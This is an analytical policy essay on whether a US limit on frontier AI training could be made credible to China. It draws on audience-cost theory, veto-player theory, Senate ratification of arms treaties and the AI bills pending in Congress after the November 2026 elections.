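The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is an awkward case for the theory because Fearon used it as a motivating example. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on television, from which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, should have concluded that Kennedy would suffer heavy political damage at home if he retreated. But according to Takei and colleagues, Trachtenberg's evidence indicates that Khrushchev gave little thought to American domestic politics. They also cite a 2011 study by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in which Khrushchev acts as though he did not understand Kennedy's position with voters. Quek draws attention to physical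 preparations for war. Just before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, Soviet intelligence told him that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. These preparations were a reducible cost, because they would be worth something only if the United States fought.

Critics of the theory give several reasons why there is little evidence for it. Leaders think unambiguous commitments are imprudent, so they leave themselves a way out. Voters care more about whether a policy is right than whether it matches an earlier speech, and they care about national honour whether or not anyone has issued a threat. Authoritarian governments may also not expect a democratic leader's voters to behave as the theory says.

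Defenders reply that historians will find few cases because a leader who expects heavy punishment for a failed bluff will avoid bluffing. That's a fair point, and the main reason political scientists turned to survey experiments. However, it explains why few leaders suffer the penalty and does much less to explain why Khrushchev seems to have ignored the possibility. An audience cost can't reassure a rival who doesn't notice it, though it can still keep the leader honest.

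### Leaders who do not face free elections

The original theory implied that democracies make more believable promises, because voters can remove a leader who breaks his word. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) adds that voters need a free press to find out what he has done abroad. China has neither a free press nor elections that could remove its leader. If Beijing quietly broke a training limit, the Chinese public would probably hear about it only from foreign governments, and state media could dismiss their claims as propaganda.

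Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as large as a democracy's, because even a ruler who doesn't answer to voters often depends on senior officials or officers who could turn against him. This works only if these people have a reason to punish him and can act together, and if foreign governments can see the danger he is in. The last condition is hard for China to meet because outsiders learn very little about arguments within the party leadership. Even if Xi would face real trouble for abandoning a limit, Washington might be unable to tell.

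Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) studied how the Chinese government sometimes allows nationalist protests against a foreign country and sometimes stops them. Allowing them is risky because a crowd protesting against Japan or the United States may turn on its own government if that government gives way. Foreign governments can see these protests and can take Beijing's decision to allow them as a sign that it will find it hard to compromise. Survey experiments in China, including one by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018), also suggest that Chinese leaders face some public disapproval for backing down.

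All of this helps a Chinese leader who wants to look immovable but does very little for one who wants to promise restraint. Nationalists punish a government for yielding to foreigners, and they might see a cap on AI training that Washington had asked for as yielding. They would be more likely to object when Beijing accepted the limit than when it abandoned it. The evidence from China would be more relevant to a limit that the party had presented as its own idea and as a matter of national prestige.

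Takei and colleagues studied how people in a threatened country see the domestic pressure on a foreign leader to follow through. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a country threatening to remove a US military base by force and then doing nothing. Respondents thought the empty threat would lower the leader's approval at home by 27 percentage points if the country was a democracy and 30 if it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two countries' threats about equally believable. So Americans may not assume that a dictator can break his word without losing support at home. But the survey dealt only with threats, and officials with access to intelligence on China may think differently from the public.

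### A promise made on the way to overwhelming power

AI could strain any of these mechanisms, because the state making the promise may expect to become much stronger. Patell and Guest examine an extreme version of the problem, in which the United States must convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. Otherwise a frightened rival might attack first. They call a policy of not using AI this way "restraint", and expressly leave aside the option of not building the AI.

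One difficulty is called the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may mean little to a country that has pulled far ahead of everyone else. If AI brings enormous economic growth, for example, a deposit of many billions of dollars could become trivial. The other difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A later president may be more aggressive than the one who made the promise, and the same president may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

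An example with made-up numbers shows how their models work. Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive United States would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage, a restrained one would gain nothing, and the rival would lose 100 if the United States exploited it. A promise that ties America's hands works if the government would lose at least 50 by breaking it, because then even an aggressive government keeps its word. Both kinds of government would make the promise, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know because neither would exploit the advantage.

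Sunk costs don't make the promise credible in this model. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. With threats, by contrast, the more determined state usually has more reason to pay. Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs, because the aggressive government can pay them and still exploit its advantage.

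Because of the type shift problem, the rival also has to consider the chance that the government will turn aggressive and break a promise it would have kept while restrained. With these numbers, the rival does better to attack if it puts that chance above 20%, which is its loss from war divided by its loss from being exploited.

Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs would be large enough without other measures. They are unsure that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain. Retaliation by other governments would matter little to a state that no longer needed them. They do expect some audience costs, since the United States might well prefer being a prosperous and admired country to ruling as a tyrant.

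Reducible costs look better to them because the loss is material and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A deposit of money must eventually be returned, and then it no longer deters, whereas chips could stay abroad indefinitely and still be useful. But somebody would have to decide how many chips are enough, and a very powerful United States might be able to take them back by force.

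Patell and Guest also consider measures that would remove the option of attack altogether, such as weapons that can fire only after an enemy has fired first. A milder idea is a mechanism that automatically disables important American assets if the United States strikes first. The nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, in which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest regard their ideas as speculative and politically unlikely, and any such device would have to withstand attempts by both sides to fool it.

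Their proposals for Congress are more conventional. If the president had to consult Congress before using force, legislators would have a chance to object, and going ahead would do him more political damage. At present he often acts first. The War Powers Resolution requires him to report within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days, but the executive branch has argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as hostilities and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

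New legislation would need careful drafting to cover attacks carried out by AI. A 2014 bill, one of three war powers reform bills that failed to become law, would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An AI attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon.

Covert action is a bigger gap. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation and before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members, or give no advance notice and explain himself later "in a timely fashion". He can keep the information from the full committees even after 180 days. Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline, an end to the 180-day exception, and notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees as well. They would also stop the Pentagon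 from limiting reports on its most secret AI-derived weapons to a few legislators. They acknowledge that new rules for such weapons might convince a rival that the weapons were coming.

### Which of these arguments apply to a training limit

The power shift problem is less severe for a promise not to train the most powerful systems than for a promise not to misuse them, because the training promise applies earlier. A government that breaks a training limit has roughly its present strength, so a rival that notices in time can still hurt it by retaliating, whereas a government that breaks a promise not to misuse AI is already dominant. The exception, as in the repeated game, is training that leaders expect to bring a decisive advantage before anyone can respond.

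The case against sunk costs applies only partly here. In the earlier example of a repeated agreement, joint restraint was worth 3 a year, racing alone 5 and mutual racing 1. Persuading a rival to hold back therefore gains an honest government 2 a year and a secret cheat 4. Over ten years, without discounting, the honest government gains 20 and a cheat that is never caught gains 40, so the cheat would accept a larger sunk cost to convince its rival. But if the rival catches it after three years, the cheat gains only 12, and a sunk cost of 15 would be worthwhile only for the honest government. How much a rival can learn from a sunk cost thus depends on how quickly it could detect cheating.

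Some sacrifices also hurt a government that plans to cheat more than one that plans to keep its promise. Destroying a large number of chips is an example, because a state that intends to race needs them more than one that intends to hold back. This is more than a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, because it limits what the government can do later, at least until it has bought replacements.

The type shift problem also applies to a training limit, since an election can replace the people who made the promise. The proposals on congressional oversight would need rewriting, because the war powers rules cover uses of force and ordering a training run is not one. An equivalent rule would require the president to notify Congress before any government agency trained a model above the limit or paid a company to train one, even in a classified project. Without such a rule, a president could break the limit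 in secret, and voters and legislators would not know to punish it.

### Whether voters would punish a broken promise to a rival

Experiments on promises to stay out of a conflict give only weak support to the idea that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to limit AI training. Patell and Guest's doubt about promises to adversaries seems even more justified for training than for the case they discuss. Many Americans would presumably be appalled if their government used AI to destroy another country's independence, but restarting a training run would trouble far fewer of them, and a president could describe it as keeping ahead of China.

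Voters might still punish a leader for breaking the promise if they wanted the limit for their own safety. They would be angry about the danger to themselves, and the broken promise to Beijing would matter mainly as a sign that they could not trust him. This anger could restrain a leader more than voters' preference for consistency, because it would not depend on anyone caring what he had told a foreign government. This restraint would also be less stable, since a year without accidents, or news of a Chinese breakthrough, could change people's minds about the limit.

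A president who wants Beijing to believe him would therefore do better to make the promise to American voters first and justify it by the risks AI poses to them. If he presents the limit as a concession that China must match, he gives voters a reason to forgive him for dropping it as soon as he says China has cheated. Beijing would learn more from what Americans think about the dangers of AI than from polls on whether presidents should keep their word.

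## How veto players protect a limit, and how they block one

Even if voters stopped caring about a training limit, a president might be unable to drop it. If the limit is a statute, he needs Congress to repeal it. In the political scientist George Tsebelis's general theory of veto players, policy changes only if every veto player prefers the new policy to the old one. According to *Democracy, Veto Players and the Depth of Regional Integration* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2008), Tsebelis shows that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart.

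This makes it harder to repeal a limit, which should reassure a rival, but it also makes it harder to pass one.

### A worked example

Suppose policy on AI training runs from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a full halt). The president wants a 2, the House of Representatives a 5, and the decisive senator, whose vote determines whether a bill passes the Senate, a 7. Each prefers the policy closer to their own position and says yes if there is a tie.

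The country starts with no limit, or 0. The president prefers a limit of 2, so he will sign anything up to 4, which is as far from 2 as 0 is, and veto anything stricter. The House and the senator would both accept much more than 4, but the least willing player sets the maximum. If Congress writes the bill, it will send him a limit of 4.

Then a new president who wants no law (0) takes office. The House refuses to repeal the law because its own position is one step from the law and five from 0. The decisive senator, who is three steps from the law and seven from 0, also refuses. Both reject a compromise cut to 3 because it would move policy further from what they want. For full repeal, both would have to move to 2 or below, which would probably take several elections.

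More generally, a policy that lies between the positions of the two most distant veto players cannot be changed, because any change makes at least one of them worse off. With the new president at 0 and the senator at 7, this applies to every policy from 0 to 7, including having no limit at all. If this president had been in office at the start, the country would never have had a limit, even with the same House and Senate. So a limit passed during a short period with a mildly sympathetic president can survive a hostile one. But if a hostile president is in office when Congress is ready to act, even briefly, the chance to pass a limit can be lost.

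In a government with only one veto player, if the leader's preferred policy moves from 6 to 1, the actual policy follows as soon as he gives the order. China's leadership could therefore adopt a stricter limit than the American 4, and do it sooner. But Washington would have to predict what one small group will want in five years, whereas Beijing could rely on the American law unless the president, the House and the decisive senator all came to want a weaker one.

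### What happens if nobody decides

The limit of 4 survived because it stayed in force until somebody changed it. If the law instead expired after four years, the reversion point (the policy that applies if nobody makes a new decision) would be 0, and the president who wants 0 would only have to refuse to sign a renewal. The House and Senate would still want a limit as much as before, but now they would be the ones who needed his agreement.

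The table shows how much the expiry date matters under different presidents, with the House still at 5 and the decisive senator at 7.

| Position of the new president | Permanent law at 4 | Law at 4 that has just expired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays at 4 | No limit |
| 1 | Stays at 4 | At most 2 |
| 2 | Stays at 4 | At most 4 |
| 3 | Stays at 4 | At most 6 |

An expiry date can help supporters of a limit. A president at 3 would block any tightening of a permanent limit of 4, but if the limit were about to expire, he would sign a 6 to avoid having no limit. For a rival, though, the right-hand column is much less reassuring, because the outcome depends on who is president in the year the law expires.

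Legislative fragmentation makes new laws harder to pass, so it protects the reversion point, which is the outcome existing law sets if Congress does not act. This helps preserve a ceiling that stays in force until Congress lifts it, but makes the ceiling harder to renew if the law sets an end date. A foreign government that wants to know how long an American limit will last should check for an expiry clause before it examines how divided Congress is.

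Fragmentation also protects a law's wording better than its effect. As training methods improve, a limit written as a number of operations would allow more capable models without anybody voting to weaken it. Restoring its original strength would require a new law, which a president who opposed any limit could block.

A limit that is hard to repeal also slows the retaliation that deters a rival from cheating. If Congress needed a year to repeal the American limit after catching China cheating, China would collect two years of gains instead of one. With the original payoffs of the repeated game, the lowest discount factor at which restraint holds would rise from 0.50 to about 0.71. Congress might well move faster, because news of Chinese cheating would change what many legislators want. It could also write the original law so that the limit is suspended if both chambers find that China has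 cheated. Letting the president make that finding alone would be quicker, but Beijing would then be relying on the president alone again.

### Whether divided government makes foreign promises more credible

Some scholars have used this reasoning to argue that democracies with divided power make better partners. Peter Cowhey, in a 1993 article on Japan and the United States, argued that although nobody is strong enough to stop a great power from going back on its word, its domestic institutions can compensate, partly by making commitments hard to reverse. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures strengthen international cooperation when they have a regular part in making agreements. An executive who has had to win legislators' support is less likely to meet resistance from them when carrying out the agreement.

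Wikisum's *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitments*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes on Cowhey, objects that other states have also accepted commitments from the Soviet Union and China. If non-democratic great powers can make their promises credible in some other way, the United States could presumably do the same, so its divided institutions might add little to its credibility.

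Fear of retaliation and concern for reputation may also make a promise believable, and any government can be subject to them, but they don't make veto players redundant. Retaliation deters a government only while it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh the gains from cheating, and that can change with a new leader or a technical breakthrough. Veto players slow down a government that has already decided it would gain from cheating, so they are most useful as a second safeguard when deterrence has failed. A state may also sign an agreement with a rival it distrusts if it would lose little from the rival's cheating.

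An authoritarian government may have veto players too. Mansfield and colleagues point out that a dictator often needs the support of the army or a party to carry out his policies. As with audience costs, though, these groups reassure foreigners only if foreigners can see what the groups want.

### What the statistics show about making agreements

Mansfield and colleagues tested how veto players affect trade agreements, using 339,910 yearly observations of nearly every pair of countries from 1950 to 2000. They used the political scientist Witold Henisz's measure of veto players, which runs from 0 to 1. A country scores higher when it has more effective branches of government outside the executive's control, and when other parties have more control of those branches. The United States, for example, scores higher under divided government.

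They then ranked trade agreements by how much each would bind its members. A preferential agreement lowers barriers on some goods, and a free trade area lowers them on most goods. A customs union adds a common tariff on outsiders, a common market lets workers and capital move freely, and an economic union coordinates taxes, spending and money. The table compares a pair of democracies with many veto players (90th percentile of the data) to a pair with few (10th percentile).

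| Type of agreement | Pairs signing per year, many veto players | Pairs signing per year, few veto players | Increase in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential agreement | Under 1 | Over 5 | Nearly 10-fold |
| Free trade area | Under 3 | About 30 | Almost 11-fold |
| Customs union | About 1 | Over 11 | 12-fold |
| Common market | Just over 2 | Almost 40 | Over 15-fold |
| Economic union | Almost none | About 2 | Over 32-fold |

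The effect is larger for deeper agreements. Mansfield and colleagues reason that a deeper agreement hurts more industries, and hurts them more, so additional veto players make it more likely that at least one answers to someone who stands to lose. A mild training limit might hurt only the few companies at the frontier. A halt would also hurt chipmakers, investors, construction firms and the states that expected new data centres, all of which have allies in Congress.

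The exact multiples deserve some caution because the study counts pairs of countries. A single agreement among 15 countries adds 105 cases, so a few large agreements can weigh heavily in the results. The study also records what governments agreed to, not whether they complied. It is good evidence that veto players obstruct demanding agreements, but it can't show that the agreements veto players accept are better kept.

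Autocracies showed the opposite pattern. Those with more veto players were five to six times as likely to join a trade agreement as those with few. One explanation in the study is that rulers use the gains from trade to keep powerful insiders loyal. A training limit would be hard to use this way because it gives a ruler very little to hand out. With few veto players, democracies were about 14 times as likely as autocracies to form a preferential agreement and almost 50 times as likely to form an economic union, but their advantage shrank to between 20% and 40% at the highest number of veto players found in both.

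However, *Domestic institutions and the ratification of international agreements* (2017), which covers 99 democracies from 1975 to 2010, finds no association between the number of veto players and how often a country makes international agreements. It does find that countries with majoritarian electoral systems made fewer agreements, while those with long-lived democratic institutions and no independent judiciary made more.

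The two findings may be compatible. A count of all agreements presumably includes many that require little change at home and create few losers, so veto players have no reason to block them. The US-China agreement to keep talking about AI is one example. A cap on the most valuable activity of some of the country's largest companies looks much more like an economic union, at least in how many people would fight it.

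Veto players can also weaken an agreement before letting it through. Postwar trade agreements that governments concluded under tighter veto-player constraints contain fewer commitments to open markets, weaker procedures for settling disputes, and more provisions that let a member opt out. The effect of veto players on these terms is typically one and a half to two times as large as the effect of democracy. This fits the worked example, in which a House at 5 and a senator at 7 had to settle for a 4. A training limit that passed Congress might well exempt military models or runs already under way, or let the president suspend it in an emergency. Beijing would then have a durable but weak American promise.

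### What they show about keeping agreements

The evidence on compliance comes mainly from human rights. Lupu (2015), in *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements*, finds that human rights treaties do more good in countries with more legislative veto players. He argues that a government can repress people either through the law or outside it. Legislators can refuse to pass repressive laws, which leaves the executive with illegal methods that are riskier for the leader and take effort to hide.

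Governments may sign the treaties they already intend to keep, which is a problem for any study of treaties' effects. Lupu tries to correct for this statistically, but no such correction can fully recreate what a government would have done without the treaty.

His argument applies reasonably well to a training limit. A president who wanted a government laboratory to train a model above the legal ceiling could ask Congress to change the law or fund an exception, and Congress could refuse. He could instead hide the project in a classified budget, but he would risk exposure, prosecution of his officials, and perhaps impeachment. Congress would therefore make a violation harder and riskier, though still possible.

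Training limits also differ from bans on repression in important ways. Victims of repression know what has happened to them and have relatives, lawyers and journalists who may speak up, whereas nobody outside a data centre need notice an illegal training run. Torturing prisoners also gives a government no lead over a foreign rival, but the pressure to break a training limit comes from that rival. Legislators who would defend prisoners against their own president might therefore side with him against China.

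Trade agreements also resemble a training limit in that each government restrains itself on condition that others do the same. But a broken trade promise is usually visible at the border within weeks, and the injured country can respond with tariffs of roughly the same size. It rarely has to worry that the violator will become too strong to punish. Executives also have more secrecy in security policy than in trade, and more freedom to act before a legislature can object.

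The finding that veto players block or dilute demanding agreements is therefore most likely to hold for AI, because it requires only that the policy hurts some powerful groups and that Congress has to vote on it. The finding that veto players help a government keep its word is less secure, because it is based on a different kind of treaty and would fail if legislators came to want to break the agreement as much as the president did.

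### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to the 1 December count in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets in January, and Trump remains president for another two years.

On the scale from 0 to 10, Trump's public position is 0. A president at 0 vetoes every limit, however mild, so Congress can enact one only by overriding the veto. If every Democrat voted for a limit, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The last Republican needed for the override would then be the decisive legislator, and would probably want a far weaker limit than the average Democrat.

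Trump may be more willing to compromise than he sounds. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him promising just before the election to "become Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won, and adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals". But he was talking about Democratic legislation in general, and nothing in the remark suggests that AI training would be part of a deal.

The Democrats are also far from acting as one player. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee with the House. These arguments are about who will write the bills, and they come before any argument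 about how strict the bills should be.

### The bills that would limit training

Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills in 2026, but very few of them would restrict training itself.

| Proposal | What it would do about training | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause training of advanced models and permanently ban superintelligence | In committee in both chambers after the election |
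| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Limit it indirectly, by holding back data centres | Introduced in the Senate in March |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits of large developers and allow the government to step in over catastrophic risks | Introduced in the House in July; under revision in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models | Introduced in the House in the summer |
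| Senate negotiators' draft | Let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a training limit in the strict sense. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it on 23 September. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would pause work on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example used about 12 times as many. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that companies could also lose their federal charters and have to hand over their technology for destruction.

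The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The bill's reversion point is unusual because the pause would continue if nobody acted. A president who wanted to end the pause would have to build the department, and the Senate would have to confirm its head. The department could then write permissive rules and approve large runs without another vote in Congress. From Beijing's point of view, the length of the pause would depend mostly on a regulator the president had chosen.

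The ban on superintelligence would be firmer, since Landes notes that only another act of Congress could reverse it. Its weakness is the definition. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a given model qualifies, and some would say existing ones already do. A foreign government would also find this test much harder to check than a count of operations.

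The bill also calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence from being built elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The American limit would take effect even without those agreements. The two countries would therefore not have to act at the same time, but opponents could argue that America would be stopping alone.

The other proposals have broader support partly because they require less. The FRONTIER Act, written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, imposes duties rather than a prohibition, and only on developers that train models above 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold. Its supporters have still had to revise it. The original would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA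 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision of 19 November would leave stronger state laws in place. The Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would also override state AI laws, so it is likely to face the same dispute.

None of these proposals has become law. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the elections. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in early January dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make theirs a top priority, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, but it would have to start over in committee and would still face a veto from the same president.

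### What might get past a veto

An override looks more plausible on some AI questions than on others. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits and the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is more than the 67 votes an override takes. The law firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

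But a vote about electricity bills is weak evidence of support for a training limit. Landes makes the same point about local ballot measures. Voters passed about 33 that restrict data centres, and their main worries were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A company can address all of these by paying for its own power and building somewhere else, and then train any model it wants.

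Supporters could instead attach a limit to a bill that the president badly wants, such as one that funds the government or the armed forces. He would then have to veto the whole bill to block the limit. In the example, a president at 0 rejects every limit that comes in a separate bill. If losing the rest of the bill would hurt him as much as moving two steps along the scale, he will accept an attached limit of up to 2. But he may instead veto the bill and blame Congress for the consequences, since Democrats need the government funded too.

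It matters to a rival which bill contains the limit. Provisions in the annual spending bills normally last for one year, so a limit placed there would have a reversion point of 0, and legislators would have to bargain over it again every autumn. The yearly defence bill can include permanent law. Lau and colleagues report that legislators were already trying to use it to tighten controls on chip exports, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent. Those controls would restrict China's computing power but not American training, so Beijing would be unlikely to see them as a sign of restraint.

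If a permanent limit passed, the filibuster would help protect it. If all 44 Republicans in the new Senate wanted to repeal the limit, they would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes. A later Republican majority would need fewer, but 41 senators could still block repeal. However, a simple majority of senators can abolish the filibuster, and a party that believed it was losing an AI race to China would have an unusually good excuse to do so.

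## What a legislature's approval tells a rival

A vote in Congress makes a training limit harder to undo and gives a rival some evidence about how long the limit will last. If only the president's party voted for it, the next change of government might end it. If senators who distrust China and have seen the intelligence voted for it too, Beijing has more reason to expect it to outlast the president's term. A treaty almost always needs votes from both parties, because neither has held the necessary 67 Senate seats since the 1960s.

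### Bargaining abroad and at home at once

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared international negotiation to a game that each leader plays at two tables. Foreign governments sit at one table, and the legislators, parties and interest groups who have to accept the result at home sit at the other. Putnam called the range of deals that could win approval at home a "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

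Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how far the United States will scale back its largest training runs in return for a fixed Chinese concession. China insists on a cut of at least 30%. The president would accept a cut of up to 80%, but the senator who casts the 67th vote would accept no more than 50%. If the president could act alone, the deal could fall anywhere between 30% and 80%. If the Senate must approve it, the cut can't exceed 50%, and the president can turn down a demand for 60% by truthfully saying that the Senate would reject it.

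A more stubborn senator, who would accept only 35%, further strengthens the president's bargaining position but leaves the two governments very little room for error. If the president misjudged the Senate and signed a deal at 40%, the Senate would reject it even though he had meant to keep it. Putnam called this involuntary defection. If the senator would accept only 25%, no deal is possible.

A president therefore has reason to exaggerate the Senate's stubbornness, and Beijing has reason to discount what he says about it. The tactic may also stop working. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, argue that partners who expect trouble in the Senate may refuse to make costly concessions or may abandon the talks. They quote a former State Department legal adviser who complained that foreign negotiators had no confidence in the executive branch's ability to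 get a controversial treaty approved. China's leaders could hardly use the tactic, since nobody expects their legislature to refuse them. For the same reason, Washington would not worry much about that legislature rejecting a treaty China's leaders had signed.

### Why senators doubt a president who wants a deal

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, model how senators judge an arms control treaty. The president knows whether the rival is likely to comply, and most senators do not. A hawk will give up more at home for an advantage over foreign rivals than a dove will. Each politician's payoff is:

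payoff = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the country spends on its military, f is the share that the rival spends, and g is higher for hawks. The first part is what remains to use at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, multiplied by how much the politician cares about it.

For example, suppose the country spends 40% and the rival 25%, and a treaty would bring them down to 30% and 16%. A rival that cheats stays at 25%. The payoffs for a dove with g at 1.21 and a hawk with g at 1.96 are:

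| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.34 | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| Hawk | 1.81 | 1.98 | 1.77 |

A dovish leader gains slightly from an agreement even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway. Senators therefore learn nothing about the rival from his signature. A hawkish leader loses if the rival cheats, so he will sign only if he expects the rival to comply, and senators can be reassured by his decision to sign.

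According to Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Schultz, writing about hawks and doves in 2005, traced the hawk's advantage to earlier work on biased advisers, whose advice is most informative when it goes against their known bias. He also pointed out that a leader of a hawkish party who makes peace moves towards the centre, where there may be votes to gain, while a dove who makes peace only confirms what voters already suspected.

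A president who thought American AI models dangerous in themselves would be in the dove's position, because he would want to slow them down whatever China did. Beijing should find his promise unusually believable while he holds office. But the Senate would find it hard to believe his assurance that China would comply, and without its approval his promise might not outlast his presidency.

### What an endorsement costs

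A dovish president can seek an endorsement of the treaty from a hawkish senator who knows the subject, usually a member of the armed services or foreign relations committee. Other senators lack the time to master the details and tend to follow a specialist they trust. The endorser can demand a concession in return, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. It is usually more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover.

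Kreps and colleagues show in their formal appendix that an endorsement the president has bought can still inform other senators, because the endorser needs a larger side payment to support an unsafe treaty. Suppose that the hawk in the table belongs to the opposition and values denying the president a victory at 0.3. If the rival will comply, the treaty raises the hawk's payoff by 0.17, so a side payment of 0.13 is enough to win his endorsement. If the rival will cheat, the treaty lowers his payoff by 0.04, so he needs 0.34. A senator who sees him endorse the treaty for 0.2 can conclude that he expects the rival to comply. This works only if the other senators can see the whole payment, which is a strong assumption about Washington.

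Without side payments, a dovish president must either propose the small cuts that the endorser would accept without payment or propose deeper cuts and risk rejection. Senators who cannot tell safe treaties from unsafe ones must reject some safe ones, because otherwise he could get any treaty approved. A rival therefore shouldn't assume that a treaty failed because senators disliked its terms. With side payments, the president can get a treaty that would suit someone whose views are about halfway between his and the endorser's, though he may decide that it isn't worth the payments.

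Political polarization increases the concessions a president must make to win ratification, because it moves the president and the decisive senator further apart and makes the opposition more eager to see the president fail. An AI limit might require even larger concessions. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups lobby on arms control, whereas trade agreements attract many that want something. The companies that train AI models and their suppliers have far more at stake than most people ever had in a missile treaty.

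Beijing would need to examine the concessions made to win Congress's approval as closely as the limit itself. Congress might ask for more military AI, cheap power for new data centres, or tighter controls on selling chips to China. Tighter chip controls would put part of the burden of the deal on China. New data centres would be worse for Beijing, because the United States would need them if it later abandoned the limit. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the extra military spending that American presidents offered in return for votes on arms treaties, but missiles that a treaty didn't cover usually didn't help the United States break it.

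### Two treaties with the Soviet Union

President Nixon, a hawk, signed the first strategic arms agreements, SALT I, in Moscow in May 1972. They limited missile defences and froze construction of new long-range missile launchers. Democrats controlled the Senate, but it approved the missile defence treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon submitted the launcher freeze as an executive agreement, which passed by 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. He had promised the military chiefs money for a new submarine and a new bomber, though his adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was determined to fund both anyway.

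President Carter had much more trouble with SALT II, which he signed in June 1979. His own party held the Senate, but he had cancelled the B-1 bomber and spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat who had helped earlier treaties through, compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, wanted to be president and opposed the treaty. That left Sam Nunn, another Democrat known for his expertise on defence. Nunn and two colleagues wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4% to 5% a year above inflation, while Carter had requested 3%. Carter resisted for months, then on 12 December announced an increase of about 4%.

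A row over Soviet troops in Cuba delayed the Senate's hearings on the SALT II treaty in 1979, and at the end of December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter then gave up on the vote. Dan Caldwell, whose history of the debate Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid to late August. Nobody can test that claim, but the senators' opinion of the Soviet Union had changed since August even though the treaty's text was the same.

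A rival can learn only so much from a Senate vote, because the vote mostly reflects what American politicians believe about the rival. If 67 senators think that China will keep a limit and that the limit benefits the United States, they have little reason to undermine it, but they may change their minds after one bad intelligence report.

### New START

The Moscow Treaty, which George W. Bush signed in 2002, required deep cuts in deployed warheads but had no inspection system of its own. Senator John Kerry called it flimsy, yet the Senate approved it 95 to 0 in March 2003.

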